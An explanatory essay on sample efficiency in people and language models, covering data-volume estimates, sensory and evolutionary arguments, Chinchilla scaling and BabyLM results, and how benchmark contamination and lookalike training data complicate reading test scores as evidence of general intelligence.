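# Sample efficiency in language models and humans, and whether benchmark-like training data undermines tests of general intelligence

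## What is sample efficiency, and why does it matter for judging test scores?

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The term comes from machine learning, but it applies to people too. We can ask how many examples a child needed to learn to talk, just as we can ask how many a program needed to learn to translate.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do badly on this measure because they learn from far more text than any person hears or reads in a lifetime. Yet leading systems match or exceed expert performance on standardised tests in subjects from law to chemistry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

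Together, these two facts make the test results hard to interpret. If someone solves a hard puzzle of a kind they have never seen, it is most likely because they are good at working things out. A model that solves it may also be good at working things out, or it may have been trained on ten thousand puzzles of the same kind, and its score would be the same either way.

### How developers train a language model

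Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English make roughly 75 words.

Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, they train the model on an enormous and varied body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers written out. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a program that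 checks a sum or runs code, or it may follow a rubric. A task together with its grader is an *RL environment*.

Training can come to resemble a test through the tasks that people choose or write for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (developers pay outside companies for some of this work). It can also happen in pretraining, because the data can include test questions that someone posted on the web.

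### Two senses of sample efficiency

Writers who compare people and models on sample efficiency often have two different quantities in view.

*Sample efficiency in training* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, counting from the start of its training or life. For a child learning to speak, this data includes every sentence the child has heard since birth.

*Sample efficiency on a new task* is how few examples or actions an already trained model, or an adult, needs to master something unfamiliar. Learning to drive is the usual example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice; the blog post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says 30. Both figures exclude the sixteen years the teenager spent seeing, moving about and watching traffic before the first lesson.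 A figure that included those years would be far larger, and would measure sample efficiency in training instead.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, assesses sample efficiency separately for pretraining and for the time of use. It calls sample efficiency in pretraining poor, since GPT-3 had seen much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. At the time of use, though, the model could often do a task after a single example or just an instruction, which the paper counts as a step towards human efficiency.

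Comparisons of sample efficiency between people and models can easily mislead if they count the examples used in fine-tuning but ignore pretraining. In an experiment from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples turned an off-the-shelf pretrained model into a strong reasoner in 26 minutes on 16 chips. Taken alone, that count would suggest that the model learns to reason from far fewer examples than a schoolchild needs. But the paper explains that the reasoning ability must have been latent in the model after pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples only brought it out. Fine-tuning on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain, which is roughly what one would expect if the examples were drawing out a skill rather than teaching it.

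The same doubt hangs over learning from a handful of examples at the time of use. The GPT-3 researchers could not tell how far their model was learning new tasks on the spot and how far it was recognising tasks it had met in training. They suspected that the answer varied: unscrambling words might really be new to the model, while translation surely was not. (They added, fairly, that nobody quite knows what humans learn from scratch either.)

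### What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes the classic recipe: split the data into training and test sets, let people do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The problems are a sample from a far larger set that someone could have written, and a model's score is interesting mainly for what it suggests about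 how the model would do on the rest. *Construct validity*, a term borrowed from psychological testing, means how well a score supports a claim about the phenomenon.

How much has to be true for that to work? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw from it, and $A$ is whatever else has to hold. On its own, $M$ is just an average over the items in one dataset. To treat it as an estimate of how the model would do on fresh items of the same kind, three things have to hold: the test data must be independent of the model (so nobody may have trained on them), the items must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. To get from there to "mathematical reasoning", or to intelligence, takes further assumptions about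 how the task relates to the ability.

So treating a score as a measure of an ability requires two inferences, one from the test items to unseen items of the same benchmark, and another from the benchmark to the ability. People tend to take the second for granted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for mostly reporting benchmark results as if they were capabilities, and Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

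Even the more limited inference from a test score has become less reliable. In the classic setup, everyone knew what was in the training set. Hardt points out that models now train on huge crawls of the internet, so the people running a test neither know nor control what was in a model's training data.

### Three kinds of exposure

Suppose a benchmark for deductive reasoning contains this item:

> Four people sit in a row. Ines sits directly to the left of Otto. Mara sits at neither end. Paul sits somewhere to the right of Otto. Who sits directly to the left of Paul?

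(Mara. The only order that fits, from left to right, is Ines, Otto, Mara, Paul.)

**Item leakage** means that this exact puzzle gets into the training data, with or without its answer, perhaps because someone put the test file on a public website. If the answer is included, the model may be able to produce "Mara" without deducing anything.

**A semantic duplicate** is the same puzzle in different words. For example, four trains leave a station one after another. The Bristol train leaves immediately before the Leeds train, the York train is neither first nor last, and the Derby train leaves some time after the Leeds train. Which train leaves immediately before the Derby train? This version shares almost no words with the original, but the deduction is identical step for step. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines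 a semantic duplicate as a training example that shares the logical structure or algorithmic core of a test item, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. A more general problem that covers the test item also counts.

They found a real pair by searching the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. One item in the programming benchmark MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. The Olmo data contained a function that does the same job slightly differently. It calls itself on each inner list, whereas the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to process. A filter that looks for matching strings of text will usually miss a pair like that.

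**Lookalike data** consists of new puzzles written in the benchmark's style by someone who has studied it, with no copies of the seating puzzle, even disguised ones. For example, a new puzzle might give six clues about five books on a shelf, with a different arrangement and a different chain of deductions. Solving it doesn't reveal the answer to the seating puzzle, but it does give practice with this kind of puzzle: the clues always concern order, it helps to draw a table of positions and cross out possibilities, and the answer is a single name.

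Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the broader term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training. It covers lookalike data and subtler practices, such as choosing the pretraining mixture by benchmark results. They say this is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data themselves. But they object that it distorts comparisons, since one family of models may seem better than another only because it trained more on the test task.

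The line between semantic duplicates and lookalike data is somewhat blurry, because anyone who writes enough ordering puzzles will eventually write one with the same structure as a test item by accident. The distinction still matters because the two undermine different conclusions from a test score. After item leakage, a model may solve the seating puzzle and fail the next one in the series, so the score is a poor guide even to performance on fresh items from the same benchmark. With lookalike data, the score can still be a good guide to fresh items, since a model that has trained on many ordering puzzles may well be good at new ones. But it becomes doubtful whether the model is good at deduction in general, such as spotting a contradiction in a contract. Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement *shallow generalization* when it reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related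 benchmarks. Keeping the test items secret from developers protects against leakage but doesn't stop anyone from writing lookalikes.

### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a model as much skill at a task as they like if they have unlimited training data or can build in unlimited knowledge. Skill at the task therefore does not show an ability to learn, which is the standard reason for counting practice against a score even when the model can now do the task.

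Chess is his leading example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned during their life, using general abilities that would have served for many other things. Playing well is therefore a sign of intelligence in a person, but not in a machine that engineers built to play chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor what its engineers learned from it carried over to anything except similar board games.

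Deep Blue had its knowledge built in by hand, but Chollet uses a thought experiment to argue that a program which learns from data is not necessarily different. In it, a program stores situations from a video game, each paired with the right move. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the nearest stored one and plays its move. This is learning only in a minimal sense, and more data does not make the program better at generalising, but with enough stored situations it will play superbly. Chollet also pointed to a real case, OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

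Chollet formally defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, so a test that measures only skill leaves out the experience. This matters little for people, because one person's lifetime of experience is not vastly larger than another's, and psychologists who design intelligence tests assume that nobody has practised for them. A model's experience, however, is enormous and often undisclosed.

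The argument shows that a model can score high without much ability to learn. It doesn't show that a high-scoring model lacks that ability, as people sometimes conclude. To judge that, we need to know how much of the training data resembles the test, not just how much data there is. A trillion tokens of novels and recipes would presumably do little to improve a model's skill at puzzles about putting things in order.

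There are also good arguments for training models on test-like tasks. Law students prepare for exams by working through past papers, and nobody thinks their marks are fraudulent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why training should not take account of the tasks a model will later face, and Chollet himself grants that performance on a task is a good measure when that task is all one wants from the system. Patel thinks models are thousands to millions of times less sample-efficient than people, but he still sees enormous value in training them for one common office task after another. The developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the inefficiency hardly matters.

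Hardt uses the exam comparison to make the opposite point. A worse student may score higher by cramming, but most people would rather have the better student who prepared less. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test, to remove differences in preparation. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks the resulting comparison depends heavily on the choice of training data. Hardt's remedy also makes models comparable only with each other, not with people. A law student has time for a few dozen past papers, while a model can practise on more cases than the student could read in a lifetime, so equal marks may reflect very different amounts of practice. In that case, the student's mark is a better guide than the model's to how each would handle a case unlike any they practised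 on. This may not matter to an employer who wants routine contracts drafted, but it will matter a lot to one whose work often involves unfamiliar problems. As Patel says, how much of a given job consists of such problems is more a question about the job than about AI.

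## How much data do people and language models learn from?

Nobody has counted every word a person takes in between birth and adulthood. Researchers estimate the total by scaling up an hourly or monthly rate, so the result depends heavily on that rate.

### A person's words

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is the simplest. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. If the person is awake 14 hours a day, that makes 28,000 words a day, about 10 million a year and 184 million by the age of 18. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 245 million tokens. Patel gives 200 million, but the difference matters little because he cites no source for the hourly rate.

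The psychologist Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that people hear at most roughly a million words a month, which comes to 60 million by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, takes in upwards of 10 million more words a year, and after 10 to 15 years their total from speech and reading could reach 400 million. Children who grow up hearing little language hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by five and, if they do not read, some 30 million by twenty.

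Patel's rate equals about 850,000 words a month, near the top of Frank's range for speech. The bottom of that range is about 240 words an hour.

The low figure is more informative than the high one. Frank points out that a child who hears much less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So 30 million words seems to be enough for ordinary, flexible reasoning, even though some people get 400 million.

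### A model's tokens

Frank uses round figures of 500 billion training tokens for GPT-3 (2020) and a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022). Training sets have grown more than tenfold since then. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) says the Chinese company Moonshot pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two V4 models and 33 trillion for the larger. DeepSeek's full dataset held a little over 32 trillion tokens, so the larger model was probably trained on most of it only about once.

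Some totals are higher still. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives 45 trillion for Inkling, a 2026 model from the American company Thinking Machines. That figure includes images, audio and video as well as text.

Kimi K2, the two DeepSeek models, Llama 4 Scout and Inkling are open models, which anyone can download. Much less is known about the training data of the leading closed models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but they only have to indicate its size by ticking one of three boxes, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI ticked that box for GPT-6 Astra (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and Anthropic ticked it for Claude Opus 5 (*Public Summary of Training Content*,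 2026). *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* points out that the same box covers SmolLM3-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts).

The other filings provide little useful information. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an audit by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave most of them a C for transparency and found only one from a Chinese developer. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The lower end of that range is consistent with what open developers disclose, but the upper end is a guess.

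### The ratio

Take a model that learned from 30 trillion tokens and a person who took in 200 million:

$$\frac{30 \times 10^{12}}{200 \times 10^{6}} = 150{,}000$$

To take in that much language at Patel's rate, a person would need 150,000 childhoods, or 2.7 million years.

How much more text a model learns from than a person varies considerably with the model and person compared. The table below lists Frank's highest and lowest totals at age twenty, converted into tokens, alongside Patel's figure. Each cell shows how many times more text the model learned from than the person did.

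| Model | Keen reader (530 million tokens) | Patel's adult (200 million) | Person who hears little and does not read (40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 500 billion | 900 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion | 1,900 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Kimi K2, 15.5 trillion | 29,000 | 78,000 | 390,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model, 33 trillion | 62,000 | 165,000 | 825,000 |

The two recent models were trained on between 30,000 and 800,000 times as much language as a person hears. In 2023 Frank put the gap at 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold, and it has widened because training sets have grown. Patel calls it "close to a million fold", which holds only for a very large training set or a person who hears very little language.

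*Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) gives a much lower figure, stating that models train on more than a trillion words, a thousand times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. That would mean the 13-year-old had taken in a billion words, or about 250 for every waking minute since birth, and people don't talk that fast, let alone all day. The more usual estimate is 100 million words by that age, which makes a trillion words 10,000 times as much.

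These ratios compare how much language people and models take in. To read them as ratios of sample efficiency in training, we would have to assume that language is the only data that counts, that both learners start from nothing, and that they end up with the same skills. All three assumptions are disputed.

### Sight, sound and touch

A child who hears the word "dog" is often looking at one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that once we count what children see, they get more data than language models do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* sets out the arithmetic from slides he presented at Harvard in 2024. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. LeCun assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

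$$2 \times 10^{6} \times 10 \times 5.76 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

The child's data comes to 1,150 terabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, stored at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, so the child receives about 57 times as much data.

The post keeps the approach but corrects the inputs. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 *bits* a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The second eye sees mostly what the first one sees, so it adds perhaps 20% rather than doubling the total. The largest open training sets now hold about 40 trillion tokens, not 10 trillion. With these changes, a four-year-old has taken in about 86 terabytes through the eyes, roughly equal to the 80 terabytes of text in the training set.

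According to the post's figures, by age twelve the child has again taken in more data than the model, about four times as much. The ratio rises to 15 if we measure the model's training text by its information content, which is smaller than its storage size because English is predictable.

James Betker, a machine-learning engineer, makes a similar case in *On the efficiency of human intelligence*. He compares a three-year-old with Llama 65B, an older Meta model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits a token. A three-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has been awake for about 47 million seconds, so the child would have to take in 474,000 bits a second to match the model's data. Betker thinks the child easily exceeds that rate. He estimates that the eyes alone take in 26 billion bits a second, treating them as two 576-megapixel cameras.

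That figure is far too high, because the optic nerves don't transmit a full picture every second. But Betker's conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the corrected rate for the optic nerves, about 12 million bits a second, is still 25 times the break-even rate.

One objection is that most of this information is repetitive, since a child may look at the same kitchen wall for years. Betker answers that internet text is repetitive too, because people keep writing about the same few subjects, and that repetition may even help a learner work out what it can ignore. These points are reasonable, but they don't show how repetitive each source is, which the comparison depends on.

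Estimates that include sensory data vary widely because there is no agreed way to convert what a person sees into an equivalent amount of text. Patel thinks that all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion would be about 300 tokens for each waking second, and a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would then have received 300 times as much data as the person, rather than 150,000 times as much. But at four bits a token, the corrected rate for the optic nerves is three million tokens a second. That is 10,000 times the rate from Patel's estimate, a large enough difference to change whether the model or the child gets more data.

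### People who cannot see or hear

Another way to test the objection is to look at people who get little of this data. Patel argues that people who are blind or deaf may lack skills tied to the missing sense, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in even less language than his figure of 200 million tokens, and that this is still enough.

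Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies the brain, makes the same point in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He thinks that more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain is visual, though he says he did not double-check this and that people dispute how to calculate it. If so, a child blind from birth gets less than a hundredth of the sensory data a sighted child gets. By the age of twelve, that would be about a seventh of the information in a 40-trillion-token training set.

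I think this is a strong reply to LeCun and Betker, but a blind child may still get more data than the model. A guess in the post is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together add as much information as sight, which would leave a blind child with about half of the total. More generally, the evidence shows that people can do without sight, or without hearing, but not that they can do without any sensory experience. Even a deafblind child can pick up a cup, feel its weight and find out what happens when it tips over.

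Byrnes also objects that the comparison is lopsided if it counts visual input for people but not for models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. A million hours is 18 times as long as a twelve-year-old has been awake. But some of that audio and video went in as transcripts, captions or other text, so we can't tell how much the model received as sound and pictures.

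Counting bits may also miss the main benefit of the senses. Someone who points at a striped, horse-shaped animal and says "zebra" is naming something the child can already pick out. A model that learns only from text has to work out what a zebra is from the words used around "zebra". Children may need so few words because they can link words to things, rather than because their senses take in so much data.

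Children also learn from a different kind of language than models do. Fyshe compares a model's training to sitting a baby in front of a browser that opens random web pages all day. Adults talk to babies in short, simple sentences, pronounce the words clearly, and stick to toys, food and whatever is in view. Babies' first words include "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum", while language models start with frequent words such as "on", "you" and "his". Frank adds that children take part in the conversation, whereas a model in pretraining can't ask anyone what a word means.

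How much this helps is unclear. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* doubts that simplified or well-ordered input matters much, because children learn most of what they know without anything like a curriculum, and adults become fluent in a language faster by living among its speakers than by taking classes. But living among speakers involves a lot of conversation, so the second example doesn't rule out Frank's explanation.

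### What evolution supplies

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a model's weights start out as random numbers. Some people therefore regard evolution as humanity's pretraining and a lifetime of learning as closer to fine-tuning. On this view, it is unfair to count a model's trillions of tokens but leave out hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of any such pretraining. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes and the weights of a frontier model at terabytes. The genome actually fits into only 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about three billion base pairs and each can take one of four values, which requires two bits. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's weights take up about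 2,000 times as much space as the genome.

The mismatch between the genome and the brain is far larger. Patel puts the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, at 100 trillion. Even if the entire genome described only synapses, it would have one bit for every 17,000 of them. So genes can't specify an adult's connections one by one, and most of the detail has to come from growth and learning.

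This rules out the idea that we inherit something like a trained model's weights. What we inherit could still be important, because a short set of instructions can greatly affect how fast a learner learns. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good "loss functions", the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. Frank mentions two other possibilities from developmental psychology, that infants are born with some core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or that the layout of the brain helps them acquire it quickly.

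Inborn rewards are another possible explanation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company, which direct a child's attention to things worth learning about. These would take little space in the genome, but evolution needed an enormous number of lives to find them. The post compares each life to one attempt in a very long run of reinforcement learning, with reproduction as the reward.

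I doubt that we can convert what humans inherit from evolution into a number of tokens and add it to the human total. Natural selection gets very little information from an animal's death compared with what the animal saw and heard while it was alive. Models inherit something too, because their developers base the design and training settings on years of earlier experiments, and nobody counts the data from those experiments in the 30 trillion tokens.

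The evolutionary argument is better as an explanation of the gap than as a reason to deny it. If evolution gave children a better way to learn, then children do learn from less data, and that is what sample efficiency in training measures. But needing less data doesn't show that the brain's learning algorithm would be better than the model's if both started from scratch, because the child starts with what evolution provided.

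### Do they learn the same things?

Comparing sample efficiency requires learners at the same level of skill, but a modern language model doesn't end up with the same skills as any one person. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral trained Large 4 in more than 160 languages. Anthropic lists Basque and Breton among the languages in its training data. The training data described in *DeepSeek-V4* includes mathematics, computer code, scientific papers and technical reports. It seems unfair to count all of this data against a model when comparing it with a teenager who speaks one language and has no profession.

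The extra languages explain little of the gap between models and people. Faisal (2026) reports in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* that Prelude 9B, an open model from a European consortium, covers 35 languages and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. But English, mathematics and code make up about 80% of its training mix. Without the rest, about 8 trillion tokens remain, which is still 40,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Other developers may use a different mix, but even if only a tenth of a 30-trillion-token training set were in English, the English text alone would be 15,000 times Patel's figure.

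Breadth of subject matter could explain more of the gap. If a model has the knowledge of a thousand specialists, and we allow 200 million tokens for each, the gap falls from 150,000-fold to 150-fold. This overstates the effect of breadth, because the specialists all learned to talk, went to school and heard much the same things as children, and the calculation counts those years a thousand times. Closing the gap completely would take 150,000 specialists with nothing in common. I don't know of a good estimate of how many people's knowledge a frontier model has, so I would treat 150 as an illustration and not as a lower bound.

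There are also skills at which people never match language models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that language models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token. No amount of data seems to be enough for a person to match the models at this, so we can't say how much less data a person needs. People learn language to talk to each other, and the ability to guess the next word of a random web page is at most a by-product.

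Frank suspected that some of the gap came from unequal tests, since researchers often give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expected a gap under fair testing because adults, who had learned from much less language, could pass most of the tests given to language models. That argument was good in 2023 but is weaker now that leading models match experts in subjects from law to chemistry, which no single adult could do. It still holds for everyday abilities such as following a story or learning a board game, which people acquire from tens of millions of words. Experiments with child-sized training sets could show how little text a model needs for those abilities alone.

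### Which count matters for test scores

The right count depends on what we want to know. Comparing how brains and models learn means allowing for the senses, evolution and breadth of knowledge, which makes the range of estimates very wide. With Patel's allowance for the senses, the model gets a few hundred times as much data as a person, but with the corrected figures for the optic nerve, a sighted child gets more than the model. Neither estimate allows for evolution or for the model's wider knowledge.

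The plain count of text is more useful for judging a test score, because what matters is how likely the test-taker is to have seen something similar before, and written tests resemble other written material. The genome contains no questions on contract law, and twelve years of looking at kitchens and playgrounds include few, though they teach a child a lot.

Someone who reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years reads between 1,000 and 2,300 books. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would fill about 250 million books of the same length. If a passage closely resembling a particular exam question appeared once in every billion tokens, a person who read 200 million tokens would have less than a one-in-five chance of reading one, while the model's training data would contain about 33,000.

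## Can larger models or better training methods close the gap?

The 150,000-fold gap is between people and today's models, which are smaller than brains. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain, with 100 trillion synapses, is 20 times as large. Larger models also learn more from each token, so a model ten or a hundred times larger than today's might need no more data than a person.

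Patel argues that it would need far more, and bases the argument on a formula from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla.

### The Chinchilla formula

The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next token: it is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with

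$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always know what a writer will put next. The second and third terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, respectively. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fit gave $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

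Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can afford a larger model only by training it on less data. At the best split, a small shift either way leaves the loss unchanged. Making the model 1% larger shrinks the parameter term by about $a$ per cent, and using 1% less data increases the data term by about $b$ per cent. These changes cancel when

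$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{N^{a}} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

With the fitted exponents, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term.

Now make the model infinitely large. The parameter term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. If $D_\infty$ is the amount of data the infinite model needs, then

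$$\frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Infinitely many parameters would therefore cut the data requirement by a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The 150,000-fold gap would shrink to just under 18,000-fold.

The result barely depends on whose constants we use. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, which give a 7.1-fold saving. Newer constants from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, again give a saving of 8.5-fold, although the exponents are quite different.

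### Most small models are far from the optimum

The derivation assumes that the developer split the training computation optimally between model size and amount of text. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text than the formula recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run, even though a larger model would have learned more from the same computation.

Suppose the best split for some budget is 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. A developer could instead train 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens for the same cost. With a tenth of the parameters, the parameter term is $10^{0.34}$ times larger, and with ten times the data, the data term is $10^{0.28}$ times smaller. The ratio between them rises from 0.82 to 3.43, and the saving becomes

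$$(1 + 3.43)^{1/0.28} \approx 204$$

An infinitely large model could match the small one with about 10 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion, a roughly 200-fold reduction. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the reduction is 163-fold.

Part of this larger saving comes from an easier target, since the small model ends up with a worse loss than the 10-billion-parameter one. The example is still realistic. The small model trains on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with a compute-optimal ratio of around 20, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 2,000 as current practice for models meant to take little compute to run.

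The tenfold figure therefore applies to compute-optimal models, not to all models. It may be about right for the very largest ones, since five trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, both within Patel's guesses, would be 20 tokens per parameter. Even a 200-fold reduction in training data would leave a 750-fold gap for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens.

### How far can the formula be trusted?

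A more serious problem is that nobody has tested the formula anywhere near the limit where it is being used. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, showing them each token only once. By comparison, a person has one token for every 500,000 synapses.

Of the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the formula fits only five badly, and these are the closest to the case Patel cares about, a huge model with little data. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar computing budgets. It is unclear why. The replication left all five out of its main fit.

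Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the calculations above support this. But the result also depends on the equation keeping the parameter and data terms separate, so that more parameters can never make the data term smaller. *Skaling* (2026) links the two terms, and in most of its comparisons the linked version predicts the losses of larger training runs better. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. The formula has been more reliable for deciding how to divide a computing budget, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), but that use concerns models near the optimum.

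These points mean that 8.5 is an extrapolation and that we should be wary of treating it as a law of nature, but they aren't evidence that larger models would learn as efficiently as people. Experiments with little data give more direct evidence.

### Training on a child's worth of words

Since 2023, researchers in a competition called BabyLM have trained language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The main track allows 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard, and a smaller track allows 10 million. The supplied text includes speech to children, everyday conversation, film subtitles and children's stories.

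One of the winning entries in 2023 recombined sentences from the training text to make extra examples, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024, was trained to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence.

Entrants had also found that training on the text more times improved their scores, so in 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes. They wanted to reduce the advantage of teams with more computing power, and they thought it implausible that a child hears the same words dozens or hundreds of times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

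Progress under the new rule was modest. In the 100-million-word track, the best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the organisers' GPT-BERT baselines reached 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat the best baseline by one point, 58.3 to 57.3. The winning method hid the words that the model was predicting least accurately during training.

The models did learn a lot of grammar. One of the tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing", and a model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Some of the 2025 models scored about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Wilcox et al. (2025), in a review of the first competition, conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble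 a child's.

This is important, because it shows that trillions of tokens aren't necessary for everything a language model does. Grammar seems to need little data. Other abilities that any 13-year-old has were mostly missing:

- On GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding of text, the models scored below people even after extra training on up to 10,000 examples of a task.
- On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, scores stayed within a few points of the 50% that guessing would give.
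- Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.
- The models couldn't reliably pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

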